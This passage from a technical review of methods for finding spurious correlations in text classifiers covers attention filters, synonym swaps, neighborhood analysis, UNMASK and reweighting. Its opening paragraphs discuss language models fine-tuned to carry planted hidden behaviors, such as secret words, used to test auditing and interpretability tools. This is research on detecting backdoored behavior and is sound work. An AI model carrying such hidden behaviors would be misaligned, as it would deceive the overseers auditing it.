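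Confirming that the model has learned the pattern is harder here than with a made-up token. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every Llama model showed its behavior more often than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models, using Qwen3-14B as the control. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than 50% of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower bound of the confidence interval for its lead over the control had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 passed. If a model rarely shows its planted behavior, a tool that fails to find it hasn't necessarily missed anything.

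How researchers plant a behavior can affect how hard it is to find, even when they have confirmed that the model learned it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that show the same behavior at similar rates on trigger prompts but learned it in different ways. Interpretability tools worked better on some of these models than on others, and changing only the source of the training data affected how well the tools worked. The paper predicts that behaviors learned in earlier stages of training will be harder to detect, which matters because natural artifacts are usually spread throughout the training data.

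Planting a behavior can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes two models that showed the same planted behavior 71% of the time. One responded normally to everyday questions, while the other repeated itself. A tool might detect such damage instead of the behavior, and would then do worse on a model that had picked up a pattern naturally.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviors that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Given a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, an AI agent had to predict whether the edit would change the behavior. Three kinds of tools that read activations had helped uncover planted behaviors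 in earlier studies, but none improved the agent's predictions for either of the two main target models.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training makes planted behaviors stand out. A model with a secret word, for instance, may have that word active internally even when the prompt is unrelated to it, so a tool only has to look for something out of place. The names "max" and "min", by contrast, are part of the prompt and look normal. When an edit did change a behavior, one tool's output stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

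Natural artifacts in text, such as "nobody", look normal in a sentence, so they are more like "max" and "min" than like a secret word. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent had to judge a proposed cause rather than find one, and it didn't use the tools used to search datasets for artifacts. Still, it is the most direct evidence so far that success with planted patterns may not carry over to natural ones.

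## Separating spurious words from legitimate ones

Most of the words that a sentiment classifier relies on are legitimate, so someone looking for artifacts must first remove them from the list of candidates. Wang and colleagues filter their attention ranking in two ways. They compare each word's importance in two datasets for the same task, then replace the word with synonyms and check whether the model's accuracy changes.

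### Comparing two datasets

The comparison assumes that a legitimate word helps predict the label in any dataset for the task, while an artifact helps in only one. "Great" and "terrible" are informative in reviews of almost anything. "Spielberg" may predict praise in film reviews, because many of the director's films were well received, but it doesn't help with restaurant reviews.

Wang and colleagues run the same model on datasets A and B, score every word in each, and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1:

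Ĩ = (I − min) / (max − min)

They then subtract each word's score in B from its score in A and rank the words by the difference. A word that scores 0.95 in film reviews (A) and 0.90 in restaurant reviews (B) gets 0.05, so it ranks below a word that scores 0.90 and 0.30, which gets 0.60.

This procedure never uses the labels in B. The scores depend only on the model's attention and predictions, so if restaurant reviewers often mentioned Spielberg and the model treated his name as a positive signal, the name could keep a high score in B. The filter catches "Spielberg" largely because restaurant reviewers hardly ever mention him, so it also catches legitimate domain-specific words. "Delicious" is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive, but film reviewers seldom use it. Wang and colleagues recognize this problem and added the synonym filter to address it.

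Leaving out words that are missing from one dataset doesn't help. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) tested whether changes in a sentiment classifier's average attribution scores could predict how much worse the classifier would do in a new domain. None of the paper's three measures worked, with correlations of 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04. The third used only words found in both domains, which left out the domain-specific words that might cause trouble and kept mostly general words like "great", whose scores barely changed. Excluding domain-specific words avoids flagging legitimate ones like "delicious", but it also misses spurious ones like "Spielberg".

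The filter makes the opposite mistake when both datasets contain the same artifact. Gururangan and colleagues found that negation predicts contradiction in both SNLI and MNLI, so comparing the two would wrongly classify "no" as legitimate.

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested how far such artifacts carry over to other datasets. They trained a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone and ran it on other NLI datasets. The classifier beat the guessing baseline by about 10% on MNLI and fell below it on the rest. Different labels in some of those datasets may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests choosing a second dataset that was written under different instructions.

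Comparing datasets that different authors wrote from the same instructions may not be enough to identify spurious words. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had several language models write hypotheses from SNLI's instructions. In SNLI, 84% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions, compared with 82% in Llama 2's version and 91% in GPT-4's. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's version, which it was not trained on. Comparing these datasets would probably make "sleeping" look legitimate too.

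### Swapping in synonyms

For each word still on the list, Wang and colleagues collect the sentences that contain it and replace it with several synonyms. These come from WordNet (a database of word meanings), DBpedia (a database built from Wikipedia) and a set of word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. They accept any word from the vectors whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.5. If the replacements change accuracy on these sentences by less than a threshold δ, they treat the word as legitimate and remove it from the list.

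"Delicious" should pass this test, because a model that has learned what the word means should make similar predictions when "tasty" replaces it. "Bread" failed the test in a kitchen review complaining that a container had let homemade bread go stale or moldy. The model correctly classified the review as negative, but its prediction changed to positive when "loaf" replaced "bread", although neither word has anything to do with the quality of the container. In a favorable review of a TV remote, changing "iPhone" to "iPod" turned the prediction negative.

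The test measures sensitivity to wording, which is only loosely related to legitimacy. If the model had treated "loaf" the same way as "bread", the filter would have cleared "bread", even if the model was using both as shortcuts. It would also clear a word that the model ignores. And a change in the prediction may only reflect a bad replacement, since the altered review contains the ungrammatical phrase "keep loaf I made fresh".

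*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) reports that bad replacements are common. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", which is right for one sense of the word but not for "I highly recommend it". Of 26,600 replacements that an attack algorithm took from WordNet to mislead a news classifier, only 20% matched the sense of the original word. An ordinary sample, not chosen to fool a classifier, might contain fewer bad replacements.

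Chiang and Lee also found that the 30 nearest neighbors of each word in the adjusted vectors included, on average, about one synonym in any sense and only 0.22 in the right sense. A similarity threshold removes most antonyms and unrelated words, but it is poor at separating the right sense from the wrong one. If a model misclassifies "I highly urge it", the filter treats the error as evidence that "recommend" is spurious, even though "recommend" is a legitimate word in a review.

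### What the annotators confirmed

Wang and colleagues compared SST-2 with Yelp reviews, and Amazon kitchen reviews with Amazon electronics reviews. They showed three crowdworkers each flagged word, along with five sentences containing it, and asked whether the word determined the sentiment. They counted a "no" as confirmation that the word was a shortcut. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that the crowdworkers confirmed at each stage.

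| Dataset | Attention ranking | After comparing datasets | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon Kitchen | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The annotators agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement). In a separate check on 25 words, 84% of the answers based on five sentences matched those based on every sentence containing the word.

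These hit rates measure whether annotators judged the words legitimate, not whether the model depends on them. Most English words don't determine sentiment, so a random sample of words from kitchen reviews would probably also score close to 100%. A filter can therefore raise its hit rate just by replacing sentiment words with words that matter less to the model. There is some sign of this in SST-2, where the average importance of the confirmed words in the top 50 fell from 0.96 to 0.85 over the three stages. Importance is on a logarithmic scale, so the underlying difference in attention may be considerable.

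For kitchen products, the attention ranking was already full of utensils and brand names, and the comparison with electronics removed general words like "definitely", so the synonym filter had nothing left to improve. The filters made a bigger difference for SST-2, but in absolute terms the number of confirmed words went from one to two and then to 16. Some of the 16 are debatable, such as "recycled", because a reviewer who calls a plot recycled is criticizing it.

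Wang and colleagues describe training the model on film reviews from SST-2 and then running it on Yelp reviews. So although the model gave weight to "burgers" and "patio" in the Yelp reviews, it can't have learned them as artifacts from Yelp.

When integrated gradients replaced attention, the final hit rates on the same check were 34% for SST-2 and 60% for Yelp. These rates differ from those with attention by the equivalent of one or two words in each list.

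### Gendered words and the effect of masking

Testing Wang and colleagues' method on short biographies did not require annotators, because the researchers who built the dataset had already listed 12 gendered words that a good model should ignore. The model's task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, and the researchers had removed 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians so that gender would predict the answer. Six of the top ten words the method flagged were on the list ("ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he" and "his"), as were nine of the top 50.

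This is a hit rate of 60% for recovering words already known to be illegitimate. It is more convincing than the kitchen result because a random sample of words would include few gendered ones. But the researchers had made the pattern unusually strong. Wang and colleagues also mention only one set of biographies, so it isn't clear what the cross-dataset comparison contributed.

Wang and colleagues found that masking the flagged words during training produced small gains at best in new domains, although it should help if those words are shortcuts. On SST-2, masking raised the accuracy of a model trained on kitchen reviews from 71.5% to 72.8%, and of one trained on electronics reviews from 73.1% to 74.1%. In the other four combinations of training and test data, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, and in one of them it fell.

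For the biographies, masking the words only during training reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9. The gap shrank because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%, while accuracy for men fell only slightly. Masking the words in both training and testing kept overall accuracy at about 97% and left a gap of 4.6 points. Other words may still have indicated gender, or the gap may have had another cause.

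### Learning the distinction from human labels

Another approach is to have people label a few hundred words as spurious or genuine, then train a classifier to label the rest. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, did this for film reviews, Kindle reviews and two toxicity datasets. They started with the words that had the largest weights in a simple bag-of-words model. Two annotators agreed on 96% of the words, and called 34% of the labeled words from film reviews and 54% of those from Kindle reviews spurious.

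To describe each word to the classifier, Wang and Culotta looked for pairs of sentences that were similar apart from the word. They compared only the five words on either side, using BERT's vectors. For N sentences s containing the word w, each with a closest match s* that lacks it, the estimated effect is

τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

where y is 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" was matched with "it works under the direction of kevin". Both are positive, so the pair contributes 0. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" was positive and its match, with "rare" in place of "refreshing", was negative, so that pair contributes 2. The second match shows the limits of a narrow window, because the sentiment of a sentence beginning "it's rare to see a movie that" depends on how it continues.

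The classifier used this estimate along with other features, such as how close the matches were. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random spurious word as more suspect than a random genuine one, was between 0.66 and 0.82. When it learned from one dataset and classified words in another for the same task, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74, clearly better than guessing (0.5). Labeling words once for several datasets would save work, but someone would still have to check the results. Many errors involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

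Unlike Wang and colleagues' filters, this method uses the sentence labels to check whether the correct answer changes with the word, which makes it closer to a test of legitimacy. But the matched sentences come from the same dataset and have the same artifacts. In SNLI, a hypothesis that resembles one with "nobody" but lacks the word is much less likely to be a contradiction, so "nobody" would probably look genuine. Wang and Culotta tested the method only on sentiment and toxicity.

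They also removed the words that the classifier scored as most likely to be spurious. This improved performance by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for Kindle reviews on sentences where spurious words pointed to the wrong label, but lowered it by about 20% on sentences where they pointed to the right one. The second group was larger, so performance on the two groups combined gradually declined.

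### How fine-tuning moves a word's neighbors

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares the words closest to a given word in RoBERTa's vector space before and after fine-tuning, which requires no labeled words, synonyms or second dataset. The nearest neighbors of "spielberg" include surnames such as "rosenberg" and "goldberg" before fine-tuning on SST-2, and "exquisite" and "remarkable" afterwards. In a toxicity dataset where 94% of the comments mentioning Canada were toxic, the neighbors of "Canada" changed from other countries to words like "stupid" and "hypocrisy".

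To turn this into a score, they take a word's K = 100 nearest neighbors before and after fine-tuning and run each neighbor through a reference classifier f*:

score = (1/K) Σ | f*(neighbor i before) − f*(neighbor i after) |

A high score means the word has moved to a part of the space where words have a different sentiment. "Wonderful" should score low because its neighbors were already positive. For the same reason, this method may handle "delicious" better than a comparison between datasets.

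Chew and colleagues first checked the score on a planted shortcut. They selected Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative. The score for "movie" was 67.4 after training on these reviews and 0.09 after training on an unbiased sample. "Film", which they had not tied to a label, scored 0.03 both times. In that test, f* was a model trained on unbiased data. No such model exists for a real dataset, so there they used the fine-tuned model itself as f*, although it may have learned the same artifacts.

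Chew and colleagues' annotators confirmed as spurious 53% of the top 50 words for SST-2, 43% for the toxicity dataset and 40% for Amazon reviews. They compare the 53% with Wang and colleagues' 32%, but the two studies checked words differently. Chew and colleagues asked annotators whether each word was "causally related to the labels", with "amazing" as an example of a related word and "computer" as an unrelated one. Wang and colleagues' annotators judged words in sample sentences.

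Some of the confirmed words are also odd, such as "witches", "pitches" and "sprites" for toxicity. The method scores all 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary, even those that are rare in the training data, so some may have moved because they are spelled like insults. A legitimate word can also move if it had no sentiment before fine-tuning. Wang and Culotta point out that "typo" is a fair sign of a negative Kindle review, but a model might learn this only from the reviews.

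### Penalizing every influential token

Harkare and colleagues skip the sorting altogether. During training, they score each token by gradient times input, computed on the model's final vectors, and flag roughly the top quarter of tokens in each text as potentially spurious. They then add a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (1/|M|) Σ a_i²

where M is the set of flagged tokens and a_i is the score of token i. In a sentence like "a truly terrific film", "terrific" is the likeliest token to be flagged. Being influential is the only criterion, so the penalty makes no distinction between artifacts and legitimate words. If it helps, that may be because it makes the model spread its reliance over more of the text.

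The gains were small. Harkare and colleagues trained on three domains, tested on a fourth, and measured the gap in F1 between the training and test domains. Tweets were the hardest test domain. The gap there was 0.244 with the method and 0.261 with randomly chosen tokens, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 across eight training runs. On film, product and hotel reviews, choosing tokens at random worked about as well as the method. The evidence that the penalty reduced the model's reliance on usernames and slang is a handful of example tweets, and the method doesn't produce a list of artifacts that people could check.

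### Words that matter only in context

One of the words that Chew and colleagues' annotators confirmed as spurious in SST-2 is "not", which no competent reader would ignore. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* uses two probabilities to separate such words from names like "Spielberg":

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that a text's correct label would change if another suitable word replaced this one.
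- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would produce the label in question.

"Spielberg" has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. "Not" has a high probability of necessity in many sentences but a low probability of sufficiency, so a model should use it together with the words around it. Annotators can say whether "Spielberg" or "excellent" determines the sentiment, but that question has no good yes-or-no answer for "not".

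Wang and colleagues' filters would probably not flag "not" as spurious. The word is common in every kind of review, so its importance is unlikely to differ much between datasets, and replacing it with "never" often changes neither the correct label nor the prediction. Both filters would therefore miss a model that treats every "not" as a sign of a bad review and so misclassifies "not bad at all".

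## Testing whether a model depends on a candidate

Annotators can judge whether a word should matter for a task, but researchers have to test a model to learn whether it depends on that word. They can delete the word, look at the model's errors on examples where the word predicts the wrong label, rewrite the text to avoid the word, or retrain the model on data in which the word no longer predicts the label. Each test has confounds that can make the model seem more or less dependent on the word than it is.

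### Deleting or masking a word

The quickest test is to delete or mask a word in many texts and count how many predictions change, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues did for "white" in the hate-speech data. But texts with missing words are unlike the training data, and Elazar and colleagues point out that a model's response to them may reflect this unfamiliarity rather than the loss of the missing information.

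In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed whole classes of words from NLI pairs and tested eight large language models on the altered pairs. With nouns removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave a single answer to at least 96% of the pairs in each of three datasets. Someone counting changed predictions would conclude that the model depended heavily on nouns, but part of the change was a general drift towards one answer.

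To correct for the drift, they averaged the model's score for each answer over all the edited pairs and subtracted this average before picking the highest score. They then calculated how much of its above-chance performance the model kept:

R = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

With three labels, a model whose accuracy falls from 83.3% to 58.3% keeps half of its performance above the 33.3% chance level. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance on MNLI before the correction and 49% after it, so about a third of the apparent loss was due to drift.

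### Errors on examples that break the pattern

Comparing a model's errors doesn't require editing any examples. SNLI's training data contain 2,368 contradictions with the word "nobody" and only 13 other examples with it. If a model has learned to treat the word as a sign of contradiction, it should make more errors on examples like those 13.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, turned this into a significance test. Suppose that 100 test examples contain a word, 90 with its usual label and 10 with another, and that the model gets five of the 100 wrong, including four of the 10. If errors fell at random, the chance of at least four landing among the 10 would be

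[ C(10,4) × 90 + C(10,5) ] / C(100,5) = 19,152 / 75,287,520

or about 1 in 3,900. Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from n.

One study took the 50 words with the highest z-statistics for each label, excluding very common words, and pooled the test examples that contained them. For RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SNLI, the p-value was at most about 2 × 10⁻²³. For QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, it ranged from 0.006 to 0.053. Pooling avoids running hundreds of tests, but it doesn't show whether a model depends on any single word.

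The main confound is that examples that break a pattern may be harder for other reasons. SNLI's premises describe photos, which don't show what people prefer, so a hypothesis with "favorite" should nearly always be neutral. Serrano and colleagues suggest that some of the exceptions may be poor examples, and a model could get those wrong without relying on the word. Patterns also overlap. Every hypothesis with "never" also contains a negation, so comparing errors cannot show which of the two a model relies on.

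### Edits that change the text but not the clue

When Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the premises, as described earlier, they left any artifacts in the hypotheses unchanged, yet RoBERTa still usually gave the new correct answer. A bag-of-words model also given both sentences got only 16% of the edited SNLI pairs right, so the new premises did not just contain new giveaway words. In a few cases in a related dataset, RoBERTa stayed confident in its old answer, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to strong artifacts that go beyond single words.

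A model trained on a dataset with artifacts is like a person who learns a task from examples that allow cheating. If someone hides the relevant context, the person has to cheat, but may still do the task properly when all the information is there. Deletion tests may likewise force a model to use clues it would otherwise ignore, which is a good reason not to infer too much from them.

Elazar and colleagues' version replaces the premise with a random one. This takes much less work but assumes that the new pair is neutral. They checked 50 pairs per dataset by hand, and the assumption held for all 50 in MNLI but only 70% in SNLI. So many SNLI captions mention "a man" or "a woman" that two unrelated sentences often seem to describe the same person. They therefore left SNLI out. They also note that a model relying on word overlap would do very well on this test, because a random premise shares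 few words with the hypothesis.

### Edits that remove the clue but not the answer

Removing a candidate while preserving the correct label tests dependence more directly, but someone has to check that the label stays the same. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) automated this check. A language model replaced or removed the word with the highest attribution score, or inserted a distracting word. An NLI model then checked that the old and new texts entailed each other, and a perplexity score flagged unnatural wording. Choosing words by attribution produced 2.3 times as many verified prediction changes as simpler strategies, which suggests that attribution scores point to words the models depend on.

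However, one of their sample edits changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and the NLI model still gave it an entailment score of 0.65. A sentiment model that changes its answer here may be responding correctly to the new meaning. Using an NLI model to check edits is also risky, because word overlap is one of the best-known shortcuts in NLI models and a small edit keeps nearly all the words.

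### UNMASK: candidates written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava combine most of these tests in UNMASK. GPT-4o first receives 5,000 training examples in small batches, without the labels, and proposes surface patterns that recur but seem irrelevant to the task. For each pattern, it also writes a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. One such line returns true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. The same code can later check whether an edit has removed the pattern.

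| Stage | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns proposed | 625 | 1,695 |
| After removing duplicate patterns | 395 | 506 |
| After checking and repairing the code | 301 | 418 |
| After merging similar rules that match the same texts | 172 | 223 |
| After statistical tests and ranking | 10 | 10 |
| Passed the comparison of errors (BERT / RoBERTa) | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Passed the edit test (BERT / RoBERTa) | 9 / 6 | 10 / 10 |

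The statistical stage uses 70% of the examples for discovery and 30% for replication. For each rule and label, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of counts at least as uneven as the observed ones if the two were unrelated. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then limits false alarms. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

and accepts the first k results. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%, while a Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, so Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.0001. The cutoff here was about 0.004.

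A rule must pass the tests again on the held-out 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The pipeline ranks the rules that pass by a mix of odds ratio, coverage and precision, groups those that tend to occur together, and keeps the top ten. The limit of ten was preset, so the other 162 MNLI rules did not necessarily fail the tests.

The comparison of errors uses examples where a rule is true but predicts the wrong label. A rule passes if the model chooses that label more often on these examples than it does when the rule is false. All ten MNLI rules passed this test for both models, but the edit test rejected one for BERT and four for RoBERTa, so errors alone may not be enough to show that a model depends on a rule.

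### The ten MNLI rules

For the edit test, GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. Code checks that the rule is now false, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the original label. If the edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure how much the tested model's probability for the rule's label changes. They count the model as depending on the rule if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points with p < 0.01.

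The shifts below appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the three rules that only BERT depended on.

| Rule and predicted label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words (entailment) | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over half the words shared (entailment) | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words (entailment) | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
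| Negation in hypothesis (contradiction) | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence (contradiction) | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise (neutral) | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis (contradiction) | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
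| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis (contradiction) | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" (contradiction) | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis (contradiction) | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

On this check, the hit rate is 90% for BERT and 60% for RoBERTa. But the ten rules amount to about three artifacts: word overlap, negation and length. Researchers had already reported all three, and GPT-4o's training data probably include their papers. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the discovery stages with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and found the same three. This makes the result more reproducible but doesn't show that the method can find unreported artifacts.

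Ravuru and Srivastava treat the last rule as a strong correlation that the models don't exploit, but the evidence for this is thin. The rule's precision and coverage imply that it matched only about six of the 1,500 held-out pairs, five of them contradictions, so its odds ratio of 10.01 is very uncertain. The edit test used 27 pairs and had a power of 0.34, so it would miss an effect of the observed size about two times in three. BERT's average shift of 7.4 points was larger than the shifts for two of the rules that passed. With the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough for this rule to pass.

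The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are more convincing, because both models received the same edits. For the rule with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, RoBERTa's t-statistic was −0.11 on 78 pairs, compared with −3.13 for BERT. The evidence is weaker for the other two rules that only BERT depended on, where RoBERTa's p-values were 0.10 and 0.17. RoBERTa also has the negation artifact, since it passed the test for negation in general.

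### What else the edits change

When several rules apply to the same example, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once, so the whole shift is attributed to each rule. If removing "no" lowers the probability by 8 points and removing "every" has no effect, an edit that removes both gives each rule a shift of 8 points. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are upper limits on the individual effects.

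Edits can also leave part of the pattern behind. In one example, the original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the construction style. In the edited version, they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The code counts the negation as gone because its list of 21 negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". This kind of error would make a model look less dependent on negation than it is.

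Changes in the correct label have the opposite effect. A human auditor read 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 kept the correct label, 45 of 50 for MNLI and 49 of 50 for CivilComments. The MNLI edits started from pairs whose correct label was the one the rule predicted, and most of the errors moved that label towards neutral. A model that classified these edited pairs correctly would therefore lower its probability for the original label. If this happened in a tenth of the pairs, and the probability fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero, the average would fall by about 10 points, which is as large as many of the shifts in the table.

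That is a worst case, because the five MNLI failures were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely". RoBERTa's tiny shift on some of the same edits also suggests that label drift doesn't explain everything. But GPT-4o's rewriting could affect predictions in other ways. It may well add new clues, since Proebsting and Poliak's results suggest that hypotheses written by GPT-4, a similar model, contain artifacts much like SNLI's. A good control would rewrite the same pairs just as heavily while keeping the rule true.

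### Why sentiment words did not pass

UNMASK also flagged ten rules each for SST-2 and IMDB, nearly all of them lists of sentiment words such as "superb" and "awful". Only five of the SST-2 rules and eight of the IMDB rules had enough examples to test. None passed, and the average shift was 0.26 points for SST-2 and 0.67 for IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right outcome because sentiment words are part of the task.

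When removing a sentiment word has little effect, redundancy is a more likely explanation than the word being a legitimate feature. The edit test measures dependence, and a good sentiment classifier should depend on sentiment words. Suppose a review contains five words of praise that each add 1 to the logit, and nothing else contributes. Removing one lowers the probability of "positive" from 99.3% to 98.2%, a drop of 1.1 points, which is below the 3-point threshold. Removing all five would lower it to 50%.

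Redundancy within the text is a better explanation for IMDB's long reviews than for SST-2's single sentences. But editing a short sentence may add redundancy, because GPT-4o usually has to leave or insert something else positive to keep the sentence positive after removing "superb".

Another of Ravuru and Srivastava's results supports this reading. When they erased the directions for the IMDB features from BERT's internal representation, its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Erasing directions is a much cruder intervention than an edit, but a model that ignored sentiment words would be unlikely to lose that much accuracy.

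Measuring changes in log-odds instead of probability would help. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, assume that a clue s and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known. An ideal classifier for the training data then satisfies

logit p(x with clue s) = logit p*(x) + log [ P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0) ]

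where p* is the probability based on the rest of the text. Switching the clue therefore changes the log-odds by the same amount in every text. If one version of a two-way clue occurs in 95% of examples with label 1 and 5% of those with label 0, switching it moves an otherwise uninformative text from 5% to 95%. A text whose other content already gives 99% moves only from 84% to 99.9%. The change in log-odds is 5.9 both times.

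### Identity terms and insults

All ten CivilComments rules passed the edit test for both models, with drops of 24 to 67 points in the probability of "toxic". These drops are far too large for label drift to explain. When the edits removed one rule at a time and left the others true, all but the interjections rule (p = 0.068) still passed for BERT.

Six rules contain words for the identity groups that CivilComments' raters marked, and together they cover all eight main groups except "male" and "female". In the BERT run reported in detail, removing racial or religious terms from a toxic comment lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points. But the largest drop, 67 points, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot", which are a legitimate feature, so a large shift does not indicate that a candidate is an artifact.

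The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and matched none of the eight groups. Insults do predict toxicity, so the high scores were correct, but someone looking for unfair treatment of identity groups would have learned nothing from the list.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the candidates to balance the data and retrained BERT's output layer. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of group and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8% with UNMASK's rules, and to 68.2% with PMI words that had passed the same statistical tests. With another repair method, product of experts, the PMI words did better, at 69.3% compared with 66.0% for UNMASK's rules. So how much a list of candidates helps to repair a model depends on the repair method.

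They also searched RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot responses, but ran only the statistical tests. They didn't check whether a reward model depended on the features they found, so those features are still only candidates. In the safety examples, refusing a request about personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for being the preferred response, which is probably what the benchmark's creators wanted. The names of Harry Potter's school houses also predicted preferred responses in one part of the benchmark, presumably because of a few questions about the books.

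### Retraining after removing the correlation

If a model depends on a word because of a correlation in its training data, removing the correlation and retraining should remove the dependence. Serrano and colleagues tried this for thousands of words at once. They gave each training example i a weight q_i, chosen so that, as nearly as possible, for every word w and label y,

Σ q_i [w in x_i and y_i = y] / Σ q_i [w in x_i] = 1 / (number of labels)

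Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. For SNLI, they included all 3,866 words that occurred at least 100 times. The average gap between a word's label shares and one third fell from 5.7 to 4.0 percentage points. For QQP, which consists of paired questions from Quora, the gap between the label shares and an even split fell from 15.4 to 4.7 points. For MNLI, the gap grew, so they did not retrain on it.

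The retrained RoBERTa models still made significantly more errors on examples with unusual labels. The p-values rose to about 10⁻¹⁴ for SNLI and to at most 10⁻⁵ for QQP, so the evidence of bias was weaker but still very strong. A p-value doesn't measure how much the dependence fell. Small networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data also showed the bias, so pretraining cannot be the only cause.

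One likely reason is a lack of variety. To balance "nobody" in SNLI, each of the 13 exceptions would need about 364 times the weight of each contradiction, and 13 sentences are too few to teach a model how the word is used outside contradictions. Weights can't help with the phrase "nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025). That paper uses a language model to write the missing counterexamples.

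Reweighting also strengthened other correlations. In a random sample of 200 two-word phrases from SNLI, the average imbalance rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points, so a model could learn much the same associations from phrases. If a model still seems to depend on a word after retraining, the researcher can't conclude that the original correlation was harmless, because a related one may have replaced it.

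Retraining works better when the researcher can supply many varied counterexamples for one known problem. Elazar and colleagues added pairs with random premises to MNLI's training data and labeled them neutral. After training on this data, T5-large, another pretrained model, changed 99.7% of its non-neutral predictions when the premise changed, up from 71.5%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. But they point out that a model can also pass this test by learning to check for shared words.

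An improvement after retraining is also weak evidence that the model depended on any particular candidate. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to rely less on the MNLI rules it had depended on, and its accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 63.8%. When they used PMI's top ten words instead, which can't represent overlap between sentences, accuracy still reached 60.5%. This second result comes from a single run, but it suggests that much of the gain did not require finding the overlap artifact that HANS tests for.

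### Larger and prompted models

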